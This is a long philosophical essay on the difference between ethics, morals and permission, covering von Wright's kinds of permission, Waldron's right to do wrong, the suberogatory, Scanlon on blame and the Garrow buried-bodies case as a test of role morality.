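# Ethics versus morals in technology policy: acts that are permitted but wrong, and what AI regulation should do about them

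## What "ethical", "moral" and "permitted" mean

Ethics and morals both concern how people ought to act, and neither is the same as the law. An act can comply with the law, a professional code or a company's policy and still be morally wrong. Most US states, for example, have no criminal law against adultery. Yet when Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,605 US adults about married people having an affair, nine in ten called it morally wrong. Another 2% found it morally acceptable, and 5% did not consider it a moral issue (FOX 13 Seattle, *When it comes to morality, there's one thing almost all Americans think*, 2026).

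People disagree about what a society should do about acts that are permitted but wrong. Some think that following the rules is enough. Others want the law to punish certain wrongs even when nobody gets hurt, and their opponents reply that the law must leave people free to commit them. AI-generated imagery is a hard new case. In August 2026 a US appeals court held that the constitution protects a person who keeps, at home, AI-generated sexual imagery of children that depicts no real child. Since 2 December 2026 the European Union has banned AI systems that produce such material. Arguments about cases like this often stall because "ethical", "moral" and "permitted" each have several meanings.

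The polls measure what people condemn, which may not be what is wrong. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* covers 20 behaviours tracked yearly, with affairs and human cloning among the least accepted. Good Faith Media's *Gallup Poll Finds Increasingly Restrictive Beliefs on Morality of Several Issues* (2026) reports that 83% of Americans called birth control morally acceptable in the May 2026 poll, down from 92% in 2022. Presumably opinion changed in those four years, rather than the morality of contraception. Gallup's question is more useful than its results, because respondents judge whether an act is morally wrong regardless of whether they think it should be legal. Gallup therefore assumes that people can tell the two apart.

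### "Ethical" and "moral"

Most philosophers use "ethical" and "moral" interchangeably. Alleva and Smith (2006), answering a reader on the website AskPhilosophers, both thought so, and Alleva added that philosophers had no agreed distinction between the words. Brink (2013) gave a later reader much the same answer but named Elizabeth Anscombe and Bernard Williams as exceptions.

Everyday English does roughly distinguish ethics, meaning a code of conduct, from morals, meaning a person's conscience. Blum (2005), in the encyclopedia entry *Ethics and Morality*, observes that people speak of "professional ethics" but hardly ever of "professional morals". Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site of the University of Texas, gives codes of conduct in medicine, law, journalism and accounting as examples of ethical standards. In this usage, a lawyer who keeps a guilty client's secret follows legal ethics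 but may still feel that she is acting against her morals.

People don't use these words very consistently. Ethics Unwrapped also notes that people say "my ethics" when they mean their personal beliefs. The Conversation's *You say morals, I say ethics* treats morality as the body of customs that people recognise as good or bad, so morals belong to the group rather than the individual. Blum observes that people who condemn premarital sex or homosexuality call it "immoral", and that "unethical" would sound odd there. He suggests that this use of the word may assume a natural order, possibly a religious one, which an act can violate without harming anybody.

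Philosophers who distinguish "ethical" from "moral" draw the line in different places. G. W. F. Hegel, in *Philosophy of Right* (1821), grants that the words share an etymology and are usually treated as synonyms, but he gives them different meanings. *Moralität*, or morality, is the standpoint of an individual who judges by personal insight and intention and takes the good as an aim. *Sittlichkeit*, which translators render as "ethical life", is the good as it already exists in the family, civil society and the state. Ethical life is a whole way of living, most of it unwritten, so Hegel's distinction is not between conscience and a code. He ranks ethical life above morality, which he considers an abstraction on its own, and complains that Kant's philosophy never gets beyond morality.

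*Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (Williams 1985) treats morality as one part of ethics. Ethics covers whatever bears on Socrates' question of how one should live, except pure selfishness. Crisp (2005) lists well-being, friendship, virtue of character and aesthetic qualities among its concerns. Morality is a narrower system that developed in the modern West around the notion of obligation, and Williams thinks it deserves special scepticism. Blum summarises it as a system in which every moral demand comes from the agent's own autonomous self and only voluntary actions are assessed. Someone who feels nothing when a friend dies has perhaps broken no obligation, and so done nothing wrong under this system, but most people would think less of him. Blum doubts that ordinary speech supports Williams's choice of words, but the distinction between broad ethics and narrow morality has been very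 influential.

Ronald Dworkin's essay *What Is a Good Life?* (The New York Review of Books, February 2011) distinguishes moral standards, which prescribe how we ought to treat others, from ethical standards, which prescribe how we ought to live ourselves. He admits that many people use the two words in a sense that erases this difference. Under his definitions, a private act that affects nobody else raises an ethical question but not a moral one, so the definitions alone settle the large question of whether such an act can be immoral.

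Jürgen Habermas draws a line like Dworkin's, but his ethical questions concern what a good life is for a particular community as well as for a particular person. Habermas (1998) assigns them to "discourses of self-clarification", in which people work out who they are and want to be. Moral questions concern which norms deserve everyone's assent because they serve the interest of all those affected. In *Once again*, a lecture on Kant and Hegel, Habermas (2021) argues that moral objections must remain decisive. He concedes to Hegel that most people behave morally only where they share a form of life and trust one another, but denies that this gives the shared form of life priority over justice. He sees no reason for citizens outraged by an injustice to defer to the idea of the good their community believes it has already achieved. González traces this way of dividing the words back to Kant and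 Hegel, and argues that framing the quarrel between liberals and communitarians (who put a community's shared good first) in these terms makes it harder to resolve.

Habermas nearly reverses everyday English usage, in which morals are personal and ethics is an impersonal code. He uses "ethics" for what belongs to a particular person or group and "morals" for what binds everyone. The reversal is incomplete because a professional code also belongs to a group, so "legal ethics" could count as ethics in both usages.

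The phrase "ethical but immoral" therefore changes its meaning with the speaker. Dworkin mentions a man who could escape poverty by taking a job in cigarette advertising, a job that morality may require him to refuse. Suppose that he takes it and someone calls the choice ethical but immoral:

| Whose usage | What the phrase would mean |
| --- | --- |
| Everyday English | His adverts comply with the industry's code, but conscience condemns them. |
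| Hegel | The job has an accepted place in his society's institutions, but his own moral judgement is against it. |
| Williams | Taking the job is defensible as part of a life as a whole, though it breaks an obligation. |
| Dworkin | He lives as he should, but wrongs other people. |
| Habermas | The job fits the life that he or his community values, but he could not justify it to everyone it affects. |

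Dworkin would object to his own row in the table, because he wants our ideas of ethics and morality to support each other. He holds that living well means striving for a good life within the limits set by human dignity. For him, a man who prospers by wronging people has not lived well, even if most people would say he has a better life.

From here on, "ethics" means the written or agreed rules of a profession, institution or field, unless the text gives another sense. "Morals" means judgements of right and wrong that are meant to hold regardless of any code or law, and an act is wrong if morality forbids it. This keeps the everyday sense of "ethics" but makes "morals" stricter than in everyday use, because a person's conscience is only their opinion about morals and can be mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality* distinguishes law from morality by law's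 explicit written rules, penalties and officials who apply them. It adds that people often judge laws on moral grounds and use moral criticism to get them changed.

### Permitted by what?

Whether an act is "permitted" depends on which rules are meant. A set of rules, such as a criminal code, a hospital's review procedure or a chatbot's usage policy, permits any act it does not forbid. One set can permit an act that another forbids. For example, an extramarital affair is permitted by the criminal law of most US states but forbidden by the teaching of the Catholic Church.

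This definition includes both acts that somebody decided to allow and acts that nobody ever thought about. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright separated them in *The Analysis of Norms*, a chapter of *Norm and Action* (1963). He argued that no lawgiver can list every possible act, because new kinds of act appear as skills and institutions change, so there are always some acts that an authority's rules do not yet cover. An act has **weak permission** if the rules do not forbid it. It has **strong permission** if the rules also cover it, which means, roughly, that the authority has considered the act and decided to allow it. An act that the rules do not cover therefore has only weak permission.

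The difference matters in practice for new technology. A company whose product does something no legislature foresaw can truthfully say that the law permits it, but this permission is weak and is no evidence that anyone found the product acceptable. An express permission is better evidence, because someone at least considered the product. It is still evidence only of what the authority decided, and authorities permit things for many reasons, including the cost of policing them.

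Lawyers may object that the law in a free country covers every act, because it allows whatever it does not forbid. Von Wright considers this principle under its Latin name, *nullum crimen sine lege* ("no crime without a law"). The principle may only limit the state's power to punish, or it may be a separate rule that permits everything the other rules do not forbid. A legal system with that rule is "closed", because every act falls under some norm. But adopting such a rule is different from deciding whether to permit a particular act.

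The opposite principle, that whatever is not permitted is forbidden, leads to a contradiction if taken literally. If no rule permits doing something and no rule permits leaving it undone, the principle forbids both, and nobody can obey it. Von Wright shows that a weaker version works, in which any act the rules do not permit is forbidden and leaving it undone is always allowed. An exam hall that admits only the items on a list follows this version.

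Strong permissions also come in degrees. With a toleration, the authority undertakes only not to interfere. If it also forbids others to hinder the act, the person has what von Wright calls a right. If it orders others to make the act possible, the person has a claim. He notes that a constitutional right to work is arguably empty for someone no employer can hire, unless it amounts to a claim. The August 2026 ruling on imagery kept at home created something like a right in this sense, held against the state. The ruling did not decide whether keeping the imagery is wrong. Philosophers call protection that covers wrong acts too a "right to do wrong".

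Logicians still argue over whether permission is more than the absence of a prohibition. Von Wright held that it is, Ross (1968) disputed this in *Directives and Norms*, and *Overcoming von Wright's anxiety* (2024) returns to the problem using tools from the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld. Some logicians also use "strong permission" in another sense, as *Obligation, free choice and the logic of weakest permissions* warns. The dispute matters little here because "permitted by S" covers both weak and strong permission, and an act permitted in either sense can be wrong.

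### Permitted and wrong at once

Whether an act is permitted depends on a particular set of rules, and whether it is wrong depends on morality, so a permitted act may or may not be wrong, and so may a forbidden one. For example, the rules that the German state backs with a fine or a prison sentence forbid crossing the road on a red light even when no car is in sight, which is arguably not wrong, but permit adultery, which many people consider wrong.

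| | Not wrong | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Permitted by S** | Lending a neighbour a ladder | Having an affair behind a spouse's back |
| **Forbidden by S** | Crossing an empty road on a red light | Burgling a house |

People will disagree about some of the placements. Anyone who believes in a general duty to obey the law would move the pedestrian out of the "not wrong" column, and 2% of Pew's respondents would presumably move the affair into it. The "not wrong" column also includes acts that are bad but not morally forbidden, such as a petty refusal of a small favour, which philosophers call suberogatory.

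Whether the top right cell, "permitted but wrong", is a contradiction depends on what permits the act. Criminal law and morality forbid different sets of acts, so an act can be legally permitted but wrong. An act cannot be morally permitted but wrong, because morality would have to both forbid it and not forbid it.

If S differs from morality, the cell of permitted but wrong acts may contain some acts, but it can also be empty. For example, a club's rules might require a tie at dinner and forbid members to do anything immoral. These rules differ from morality because they also forbid an open collar. But they forbid everything in F(M), so no act can be both permitted by the club and wrong. Most criminal and professional codes have no clause forbidding immoral acts, or have one so vague that people must decide what is immoral before they can apply it.

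The same notation shows the flaw in the common argument "it's allowed, so it can't be wrong." If "allowed" means morally allowed, the conclusion follows, but the speaker has assumed the point in dispute. If it means legally allowed, the premise may well be true, but the conclusion doesn't follow.

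## How an act can be permitted and still wrong

An act can be legal and still morally wrong. But people who say "you have a right to do that, but it's wrong" often mean a moral right, one that would hold even if no law protected it. Morality then seems to protect an act that it also forbids.

Jeremy Waldron's *A Right to Do Wrong* (1981) argues that an act can be permitted and still wrong without contradiction, because morality can forbid an act and also forbid other people to stop it. Julia Driver's *The Suberogatory* (1992) describes acts that are bad although morality does not forbid them. Scanlon's *Moral Dimensions* (2008) separates whether an act is permissible from what it reveals about the person who does it. Only Waldron's argument concerns acts that are wrong in the strict sense that morality forbids them. Driver and Scanlon explain how an act can deserve criticism, or the person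 who does it blame, when morality does not forbid the act, and this may be all that some people mean by "permitted but wrong".

### Waldron's lottery winner

Wright (2009), in *Subjectivity and Fallibility in the Instrumental and Epistemic Defenses*, lists Waldron's examples of people who seem to act wrongly but also seem to have a right that nobody interfere. A lottery winner gives nothing to charity, someone works for an organisation with racist leanings, a campaign worker manipulates simple-minded voters, an athlete enters a racially segregated competition, and a man is rude in a railway carriage. The idea is older than Waldron's article. Mautner (1993) finds it in the work of Francis Hutcheson, who taught moral philosophy in Glasgow in the eighteenth century.

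The puzzle comes from an ambiguity in the word "right", which Wesley Hohfeld's analysis removes. Hohfeld broke rights down into four basic components, two of which matter here. A person has a **liberty** (Hohfeld's word was "privilege") to do something if she has no duty not to do it. She has a **claim** if somebody else owes her a duty. A homeowner's claim that strangers stay out of her house, for example, is the same thing as the strangers' duty to stay out. Georg Henrik von Wright used "right" to mean a permission with protection added, whereas a Hohfeldian claim can protect a person who has no permission at all.

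Suppose that morality requires the lottery winner to give some of the money away. Keeping it all is then wrong, so she has a duty not to do it and lacks the liberty to do it. But she may still have a claim that nobody take the money or force her to donate, which means that everyone else has a duty to leave her alone. These duties fall on different people, and everyone could comply with them if she gave willingly and nobody forced her. If she keeps all the money, she breaks her own duty, but that does not release other people from theirs. Saying that she has a right to keep it all is contradictory only if "right" means a liberty, because she would then both have and lack a duty to give.

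So the winner is morally protected when she keeps all the money, even though she has no moral permission to keep it. Her right also gives her no reason to keep it. Muñoz gives an example of people missing this point in *The Right to Do Wrong*, a review of Mark Osiel's book of the same title. A woman who refuses a flu shot may well have the right to decide what happens to her body. But if a friend tells her that she ought to get the shot, citing that right doesn't answer him, because he never denied that she has it.

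Other philosophers have tried to explain the puzzle away by calling either the right or the wrong "prima facie", meaning roughly that it only seems to be there until someone looks more closely. Pomona College's *Rights to Do Wrong*, a page of class notes, instead uses the distinction between liberties and claims to show that such a right is possible. According to a companion outline from Pomona, Waldron rejects the prima facie reading because his examples seem to involve real rights to do things that are really wrong. The lottery winner's case supports his view, since someone could know everything about her finances and the charity's needs and still think both that she ought to give and that nobody may make her.

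As Wright explains, however, there can't be a general right to do wrong. If someone has a moral right to do something, stopping her is wrong. A right to do any wrong act would therefore also protect the people who stopped her, and so contradict itself. The winner's protection has to come from an ordinary right, such as the right to control her own property, which happens to cover a few wrong acts along with many innocent ones.

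A student in the Pomona class objected that Waldron had shown only a right against some kinds of interference. A man who says racist things may have a right not to be bludgeoned, but other people are free to talk over him, so it seems odd to conclude that he has a right to say them. The objection leaves the logic intact, but it shows that "a right to do wrong" is shorthand for claims against particular people doing particular things. The lottery winner may have a claim against thieves and tax collectors but none against friends who stop inviting her to dinner. Similarly, a right against prosecution by the state need not include a right to a company's help.

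### Does autonomy need wrong options?

Hohfeld's distinction proves only that a right to do wrong is possible. Waldron also claimed that anyone who believes in moral rights must accept some rights to do wrong, because of what rights are for.

He observes that people defend rights in general terms. They defend the lottery winner by saying that spending her own money belongs to a range of choices that are hers to make, not by arguing that this purchase is good for her. The range deserves protection because choices within it let people decide what sort of person to be, a value Wright calls autonomy.

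Waldron then asks what would be left if rights covered no wrong acts. He sorts acts into those that morality requires, those that it prohibits and those to which it is indifferent. If morality calls for one of the options, he takes all the alternatives to be wrong, so a right that excluded wrong acts would leave the person no choice. If morality calls for none of the options, the person can choose freely, but only among what Waldron calls "the banalities and trivia of human life". Muñoz's example is choosing between chocolate and vanilla ice cream. Waldron concludes that rights can protect important choices only if they protect some wrong ones.

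Wright thinks this sorting leaves too much out. It has no place for acts that are good but not required, such as giving a charity far more than anyone could demand. Morally neutral choices can also be momentous, such as becoming a philosopher instead of joining the family business. Bolinger (2017), in *Revisiting the Right to Do Wrong*, argues similarly that people can develop their moral character by choosing among permissible acts that differ in moral worth, and can define themselves by choosing among neutral acts that differ in other ways. These objections seem to defeat the claim that rights *must* cover wrongs. A person who could choose her work, friends and causes would still have a life of her own without a right to do wrong.

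In *Defending the right to do wrong*, Herstein (2012) argues for a more modest version of this right, which he describes as a right against the enforcement of one's own duties. He argues that an autonomous life requires some protected choice to do wrong. In his view, the objections show at most that autonomy supports such rights less often, or less strongly, than their defenders had supposed, not that the idea is incoherent.

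A better reason to leave wrongdoers alone may be that other people are bad at intervening. Wright argues that even if rights exist to promote autonomy, observers can't tell which acts help a person become autonomous, so they can't judge when to step in. A woman who marches with a racist group might meet frightened children along the route and lose her prejudice, or she might come home more convinced. A winner forced to give might discover compassion or only resentment. Observers also tend to mistake their own distaste for concern about the person. General rights that forbid case-by-case meddling will therefore serve autonomy better in the long run, even though they protect some acts that do the agent no good. Wright compares this with rule utilitarianism, the view that people do more good by following well-chosen rules than by calculating the effects of every act. Bolinger also appeals to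 caution, to explain why people keep believing in a right to do wrong even if no such right exists.

An argument from fallibility protects wrongdoers only while other people are ignorant, since an observer who knew that intervening would work would have no reason left to hold back. Wright's second argument starts from the liberal principle that any restriction must be justifiable to the person it restricts. If the only ground for stopping someone is that her act is wrong, she has to know that it is wrong before the restriction is justified to her. Wright accepts that neither argument gives much support to a right to do wrong *knowingly*. This is awkward in the lottery case, because a winner who keeps the money while admitting that she ought to give would have less protection than one who never cared whether she ought to.

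### Which wrongs a right can protect

Waldron's examples are mostly mild. It's easy to agree that nobody should force a man to be polite on a train, but it's much harder to say what the argument implies about serious wrongs.

William Galston, replying to Waldron in 1983, objected that the thesis can apply only to wrongs that do not violate other people's rights. Hohfeld's terms help explain this limit. A murderer's intended victim has a claim not to be killed, and most people think this claim makes it permissible to defend the victim by force. If the murderer had a claim against interference, everyone would have a duty not to interfere, so defending the victim would be both permissible and forbidden.

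Wellman (2021) quotes Galston's remark in *Do Legitimate States Have a Right to Do Wrong?* and uses the same limit against the political philosopher Anna Stilz's argument that legitimate states have such a right. Wellman grants that individuals have a claim against interference with acts that are bad but permissible, but denies that the claim extends to acts that violate other people's rights. A state therefore can't appeal to the individual's right to justify committing injustices. He also argues that the value of collective self-determination can't justify them, and that even if it could, it would justify only injustices against the state's own citizens. Wellman concedes less to individuals than Waldron wanted, since Waldron meant to protect acts that are actually wrong.

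Galston's limit doesn't sort wrongs by how grave they are. Stealing a pencil is trivial but violates someone's rights, while working for a racist organisation may be a serious wrong even if it violates no particular person's rights. The limit also requires people to agree first on what rights there are. Suppose a man lets a toddler drown because wading in would ruin his expensive suit. If the toddler has a right to rescue, the man has no protection. If not, the limit allows him a claim against being made to help, which hardly anyone would accept. A defender of Waldron could say that the claim exists but a child's life outweighs it or, following Herstein, that autonomy provides only a weak reason here. Either way, the strength of the protection depends on what is at stake.

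*A Revision on Waldron's Autonomy Defense of Moral Rights* (Callaghan, 2022) replaces Waldron's three kinds of act with two: acts on which people can reasonably disagree morally, and acts on which they can't. Callaghan argues that rights against interference apply only to the first kind, because unquestionably permissible acts don't normally need such a right and unquestionably impermissible acts can't be protected by one.

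This proposal deals with the drowning toddler without a theory of children's rights, since no reasonable person thinks a suit is worth more than a child. The lottery winner probably keeps her protection, because reasonable people disagree about how much the lucky owe to charity. The member of the racist organisation may well lose his, which Waldron would regret. The proposal's weakness is that someone has to decide which disagreements are reasonable. A majority that is very sure of its morals will find few of them reasonable, and the people who most need a right against interference are often those whose conduct the majority considers indisputably wrong.

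The two limits also set different tests for whether someone has a *moral* right to keep at home the kind of imagery at issue in the August 2026 ruling. Under Galston's limit, the answer depends on whether keeping it violates anyone's rights. Under Callaghan's, it depends on whether a reasonable person could think that keeping it is morally acceptable, and evidence about victims matters only so far as it affects what a reasonable person could think. A constitution can protect the owner whether or not keeping the imagery passes either test.

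### Bad but not forbidden

Some acts that people describe as "within your rights, but wrong" are probably not wrong in the strict sense. *Defending the Suberogatory* (Atkins and Nance, 2015) describes two such examples from Driver. In the first, a train passenger who prefers the window takes the last window seat, knowing that this will keep a happy couple from sitting together. Giving up the seat would be generous, and more than morality requires. Taking it is within the passenger's rights, but seems worse than neutral. In the second, a woman who once helped a friend move now needs his help with her own move. It seems too strong to say that he is obliged to help, since she never made her favour conditional on his returning it. Still, there is something bad about refusing when he has nothing else to do.

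Driver calls such acts suberogatory, in contrast to supererogatory acts, which are good to do but not required. She notes that the idea has roots in Islamic philosophy. Earlier philosophers writing in English had similar ideas, with Roderick Chisholm describing some acts as "offensive" and Judith Jarvis Thomson describing some as "indecent." Driver also applies the category to some abortions, a use that Atkins and Nance hesitate to endorse.

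Liberto (2012) argues in *Denying the Suberogatory* that the category is unnecessary, and that Driver wrongly assumes every impermissible act violates somebody's rights. Letting the toddler drown and insulting a child about his weight for no good reason are both impermissible, but in her view neither violates a right. She calls such acts "mere wrongs". Other people have a moral reason to prevent a rights violation, but they do not necessarily have one to prevent a mere wrong, and they have a moral reason not to interfere with it.

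We can then sort Driver's cases into neutral acts and mere wrongs by filling in the details. Taking the window seat is wrong if the couple on the train announce that these are their last hours together before one of them leaves for war, but it may be all right if they're on their daily commute. Liberto warns philosophers against inventing a moral category to avoid deciding hard cases, and Atkins and Nance agree.

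Atkins and Nance disagree with her about mere wrongs. "Impermissible" ordinarily means forbidden, and they find it hard to take seriously the idea that an act is forbidden if nobody has any reason to prevent it and everyone has a reason not to. Likewise, if letting the toddler drown is a mere wrong, saving him is obligatory, yet there may be no reason to compel anyone to do it. They think it more natural that there is always *some* reason to interfere with an impermissible act, though stronger reasons may override it. Waldron could accept this and count his lottery winner's claim among the stronger reasons.

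This argument is less decisive than it looks, because an obligation applies to the person acting, while a reason to interfere is a reason for other people. Gratitude may be a counterexample. Suppose a man owes his sister thanks for years of care. A bystander has little reason to threaten him into thanking her, since thanks given under threat are worthless, but this hardly shows that he never owed her thanks.

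Atkins and Nance's other argument is stronger. They invent a category of "mere duties", acts that are obligatory even if nobody has any reason to compel them, and show how it could eliminate the *super*erogatory, the category of acts that go beyond duty. The standard example of such an act is a soldier jumping on a grenade to save his comrades. If there are mere duties, one could say that he was obliged to jump but that it was nobody's business to make him do it. Almost no one would accept this. Atkins and Nance conclude that we must accept both the suberogatory and the supererogatory or reject both, unless someone finds a relevant difference between them. Liberto had suggested that her argument left the supererogatory untouched, but according to Atkins and Nance she did not supply such a difference.

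Both sides appeal to what "impermissible" ordinarily means, and psychologists have tested whether ordinary speakers separate the permissible from the good. In *Within your rights*, Murray, Jiménez-Leal and Amaya report four experiments with 1,438 participants. In the first, 311 people judged scenarios adapted from Driver. In one scenario, a plane passenger declines to swap seats so that newlyweds can sit together. In another, a woman who wins an office raffle takes a trip to Disney World that she doesn't much care about instead of letting the cash go to hurricane relief. On scales from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral, the ungenerous choices averaged about 36 for goodness, which is on the bad side, and about 62 for permissibility. Later experiments found that judgements about a person's rights predicted whether participants thought an act permissible, while judgements about character predicted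 whether they thought it right or wrong.

Several earlier studies had found that people treat "wrong" and "impermissible" as nearly the same. Murray and his co-authors attribute this to the scenarios in those studies, which rarely put rights and character in conflict. Their result supports Driver more than Waldron, because the first experiment asked whether acts were permissible and whether they were good or bad, but not whether they were wrong. It therefore found acts that people consider bad but permissible. It shows that many people separate badness from impermissibility, but not that they are correct to do so, and a permissibility score of 62 indicates only weak agreement that the acts are permissible.

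*The Suberogatory as Bad Character* (Culak, 2025) also defends the category against Liberto and connects it with character. Some people are disposed to do bad things that are only just permissible. We can't learn much about a person from one refusal to swap seats, but most people would avoid someone who never gave up anything he wasn't obliged to.

Morality forbids grave wrongs, so by definition they aren't suberogatory. Anyone who calls an act suberogatory is therefore claiming that it isn't a grave wrong, and has to argue for that. A suberogatory act can still have a grave outcome. In another scenario from *Within your rights*, a man has severe kidney failure, and his cousin, the only known compatible donor, doesn't offer a kidney. The man may die as a result, but many people would still say that nobody is obliged to give up an organ.

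### Permissibility, meaning and blame

On many theories of blame, only wrong acts are blameworthy, so the passenger who keeps the window seat could not deserve blame. In a later lecture, *Blame and the Suberogatory*, Driver argues instead that people who insist on their rights when the balance of moral reasons is against doing so can be blameworthy without having acted wrongly. Scanlon's account of blame helps explain how.

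According to Grover's review of *Moral Dimensions*, Scanlon argues that whether an act is permissible rarely depends on the agent's reasons for doing it. It depends mainly on the considerations for and against the act, regardless of which ones the agent has in mind. The agent's reasons do determine the act's meaning, which is what blame responds to. By "meaning", Scanlon means the significance, for the agent and for other people, of the agent's willingness to do the act for those reasons.

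Scanlon's best-known test case is bombing in war. Tactical bombers and terrorists may kill the same number of non-combatants, but he argues that their acts differ morally in what can justify them. Destroying a munitions factory may justify a raid that also kills civilians nearby, while killing civilians to frighten the survivors has no such justification. The doctrine of double effect instead locates the difference in their aims, because terrorists intend the deaths and tactical bombers only foresee them. Scanlon considers the doctrine's appeal illusory. The difference in justification holds whatever the pilot is thinking. If the raid on the factory is justified, it doesn't become impermissible because one pilot enjoys the thought of dead civilians, although his enjoyment reveals something terrible about him to his comrades.

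Intentions can still affect permissibility indirectly, because they help predict what a person will do. If a man breaks a promise in order to hurt someone, others have reason to expect him to do more harm.

For Scanlon, to blame someone is to judge that her attitudes have damaged the relations other people can have with her, and to change one's own attitude to match, for instance by trusting her less or ending a friendship. This goes beyond having a low opinion of her but falls short of punishing her. In *Shoulds and Shouldn'ts*, in the London Review of Books, Allan Gibbard calls the half of the book on blame revolutionary and the half on permissibility masterful "housekeeping".

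Suppose two lottery winners refuse to give to a charity that nobody has a duty to support. One needs the money for her mother's care, and the other despises the ethnic group the charity serves. Scanlon would probably say that both refusals are permissible, but a neighbour from that group has good reason to treat the second winner differently from then on. When people call the second winner's refusal "allowed but wrong", they may be objecting to her contempt.

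Discrimination makes it hard to separate an act's permissibility cleanly from the agent's reasons. An employer may turn down an applicant because she lacks experience, but if he turns her down because of her race, most people would say that his reason makes the rejection impermissible. The example is consistent with Scanlon's claim that permissibility *rarely* depends on the agent's reasons, but it suggests that some of the exceptions are important.

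Scanlon's distinction applies to grave acts as well as petty ones. Terror bombing is impermissible even when the bomber sincerely hopes to shorten the war, though his sincerity may affect how much he is to blame. A person can also deserve severe blame for a permissible act. A doctor who gives a patient the correct treatment while hoping it will fail has acted permissibly, but the patient would be right never to trust her again. Outrage at a permitted act may therefore be a justified response to the person without showing that the act was wrong.

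### Interference, criticism and blame

The accounts are compatible, and one person could accept all of them, but they have different practical consequences.

| | Is the act wrong? | Interference | Criticism | Blame |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Waldron** | Yes | Others have a duty not to stop the act, if a right covers it | Fair, because having a right is no reason to use it | Usually fair, because the agent breaks a duty |
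| **Driver** | No, but it is bad | There is no wrong to prevent | Fair, because the act is bad | Possible without any wrongdoing |
| **Scanlon** | Not if it is morally permissible | A bad attitude does not usually make the act impermissible | May concern the act or the attitude behind it | Depends on what the act means |

None of them settles how harsh the criticism may be, and harsh criticism can hurt as much as interference. In the book Muñoz reviews, Osiel argues that informal stigma often keeps people from abusing their legal rights, which allows the law to grant broader rights than it otherwise could. In the United States, for example, shame discourages people from declaring bankruptcy merely for convenience, so courts can pry less into applicants' affairs. But the same shame falls on people who went bankrupt through no fault of their own, some of whom are shunned at church.

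## The view that following the code is enough

People accused of acting wrongly at work often reply that they followed the rules. That doesn't make the act right, but they may be making the more sensible claim that a lawyer, researcher or engineer should follow the code of her field instead of her own moral judgement, because people who do so will act better on the whole.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave a general form of this argument in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Roughly, he argued that a person should accept an authority if she will do better by following its directives than by working out for herself what to do. She must then let the directives replace her own weighing of reasons. For example, a driver gets little benefit from traffic lights if she decides at every red light whether it's worth stopping.

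Codes have advantages over private judgement. Anyone can read them beforehand, so a client knows what her lawyer will do with a secret. People who disagree about morals can still agree on a code, or at least on who gets to write it. A code can also divide up a job that nobody could do well alone. In a criminal trial, the defence lawyer speaks only for the defendant, the prosecutor presents the case against him, and a judge or jury decides. A defence lawyer who worked hard only for clients she believed innocent would in effect be deciding guilt herself, which is the job of the judge or jury.

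The argument from divided work is the most ambitious because, if it is right, people must sometimes do things at work that would be wrong for anyone else. Law schools usually test it on a murder case from upstate New York.

### The Lake Pleasant case

In the summer of 1973, according to ABA Journal's *The Toughest Call*, a court appointed Frank Armani and Francis Belge to defend Robert Garrow, who was charged with murdering an 18-year-old camper. *The Buried Bodies Case* (Lerman, Armani and colleagues, 2007) gives the rest of the story, much of it as Armani told it to a conference of lawyers more than thirty years later.

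Garrow told his lawyers that he had also killed two missing girls, Alicia Hauck and Susan Petz, and where he had left them. The lawyers went to look, partly because Petz might still have been alive. They found and photographed the remains, and kept the secret for months while the families begged for news. Hauck's father worked at the courthouse, and Armani used to leave his office by the back door to avoid him. The lawyers tried to trade the locations for a plea bargain, but the prosecutors refused.

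The secret came out when Garrow, testifying in support of an insanity defence, admitted the other killings. Both lawyers received death threats and lost most of their work, and their families had to leave town. A grand jury indicted Belge, but not Armani, for failing to report a dead body, and the courts threw out the charge. Crime Library, a true-crime website, reports that the New York State Bar Association found no breach of legal ethics. Many people wondered why neither lawyer had phoned in an anonymous tip. Crime Library adds that some legal experts thought this too would have broken the lawyers' oath, since the police could have used hairs, fibres or blood from the scene against Garrow.

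The law professor Monroe Freedman defended the two lawyers at the time, and Armani called Freedman's writings his "only ray of hope". At the conference, Freedman restated his view that a lawyer serves the public by serving each client with zeal, because the right to a lawyer and the right not to incriminate oneself protect everyone against an all-powerful government. If lawyers passed confessions to the police, a defendant who trusted his lawyer would in effect be testifying against himself. Defendants would soon learn to say nothing, and Garrow would probably have kept quiet too, so requiring disclosure might not have helped the families of a later killer's victims.

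That is a good argument for the rule, but it was little comfort to the Haucks. Garrow had already talked, and one phone call would have ended their search. Anyone who defends the lawyers has to say that the rule's benefits to other people justified not telling these parents what the lawyers knew.

Armani himself seems to have thought so, but not because of the code. He did not know that New York's canons of legal ethics existed. He relied on the oath he took when he became a lawyer, to keep his clients' secrets. When a television interviewer asked why he had stayed silent, he answered that it was a question of "which is the higher moral good". He later decided that the duty had limits. After his conviction, Garrow escaped from prison, leaving behind a list of intended victims that included both lawyers. Armani told the police how Garrow behaved during manhunts, and they found Garrow and shot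 him dead. "Nothing goes before that," Armani said of the threat to his family. Armani is the profession's best-known example of loyalty to a role, but he made up his own mind both times, and agreed with the code the first time.

### Can a role cancel a wrong?

Philosophers use the term **role morality** for the idea that a social role can change what a person ought to do. Few people dispute that a mother may feed her own children first, or that a referee must not help his home team. In *Lawyers as Professionals* (1975), Richard Wasserstrom asked how far the idea extends. He observed that lawyers learn to ignore considerations that would matter to anybody else, such as whether a client deserves to win. This makes their moral world simpler than other people's and, he suspected, more comfortable. He thought ignoring such considerations was easiest to defend in criminal cases, and doubted that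 lawyers should do it in all their other work.

Armani's mother raised a similar doubt. She asked her son if he was insane, and when he compared his duty to a priest's, she replied that he wasn't a priest. She conceded that a role can require silence about a murder but denied that his did. The existence of his role could not by itself prove her wrong.

David Luban argued in *Lawyers and Justice* (1988) that Armani's silence has to be justified by the duty of confidentiality, the duty by the defence lawyer's role, and the role by the adversary system, in which each side argues its own case. The system, in turn, has to do enough good to justify everything that depends on it. Luban thought it does in criminal trials, where it shields a lone defendant from the state. In civil cases, he found little to support it except that the alternatives are no better and changing it would be disruptive. That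 may be a reason to keep the system, but it is a poor excuse for seriously harming somebody.

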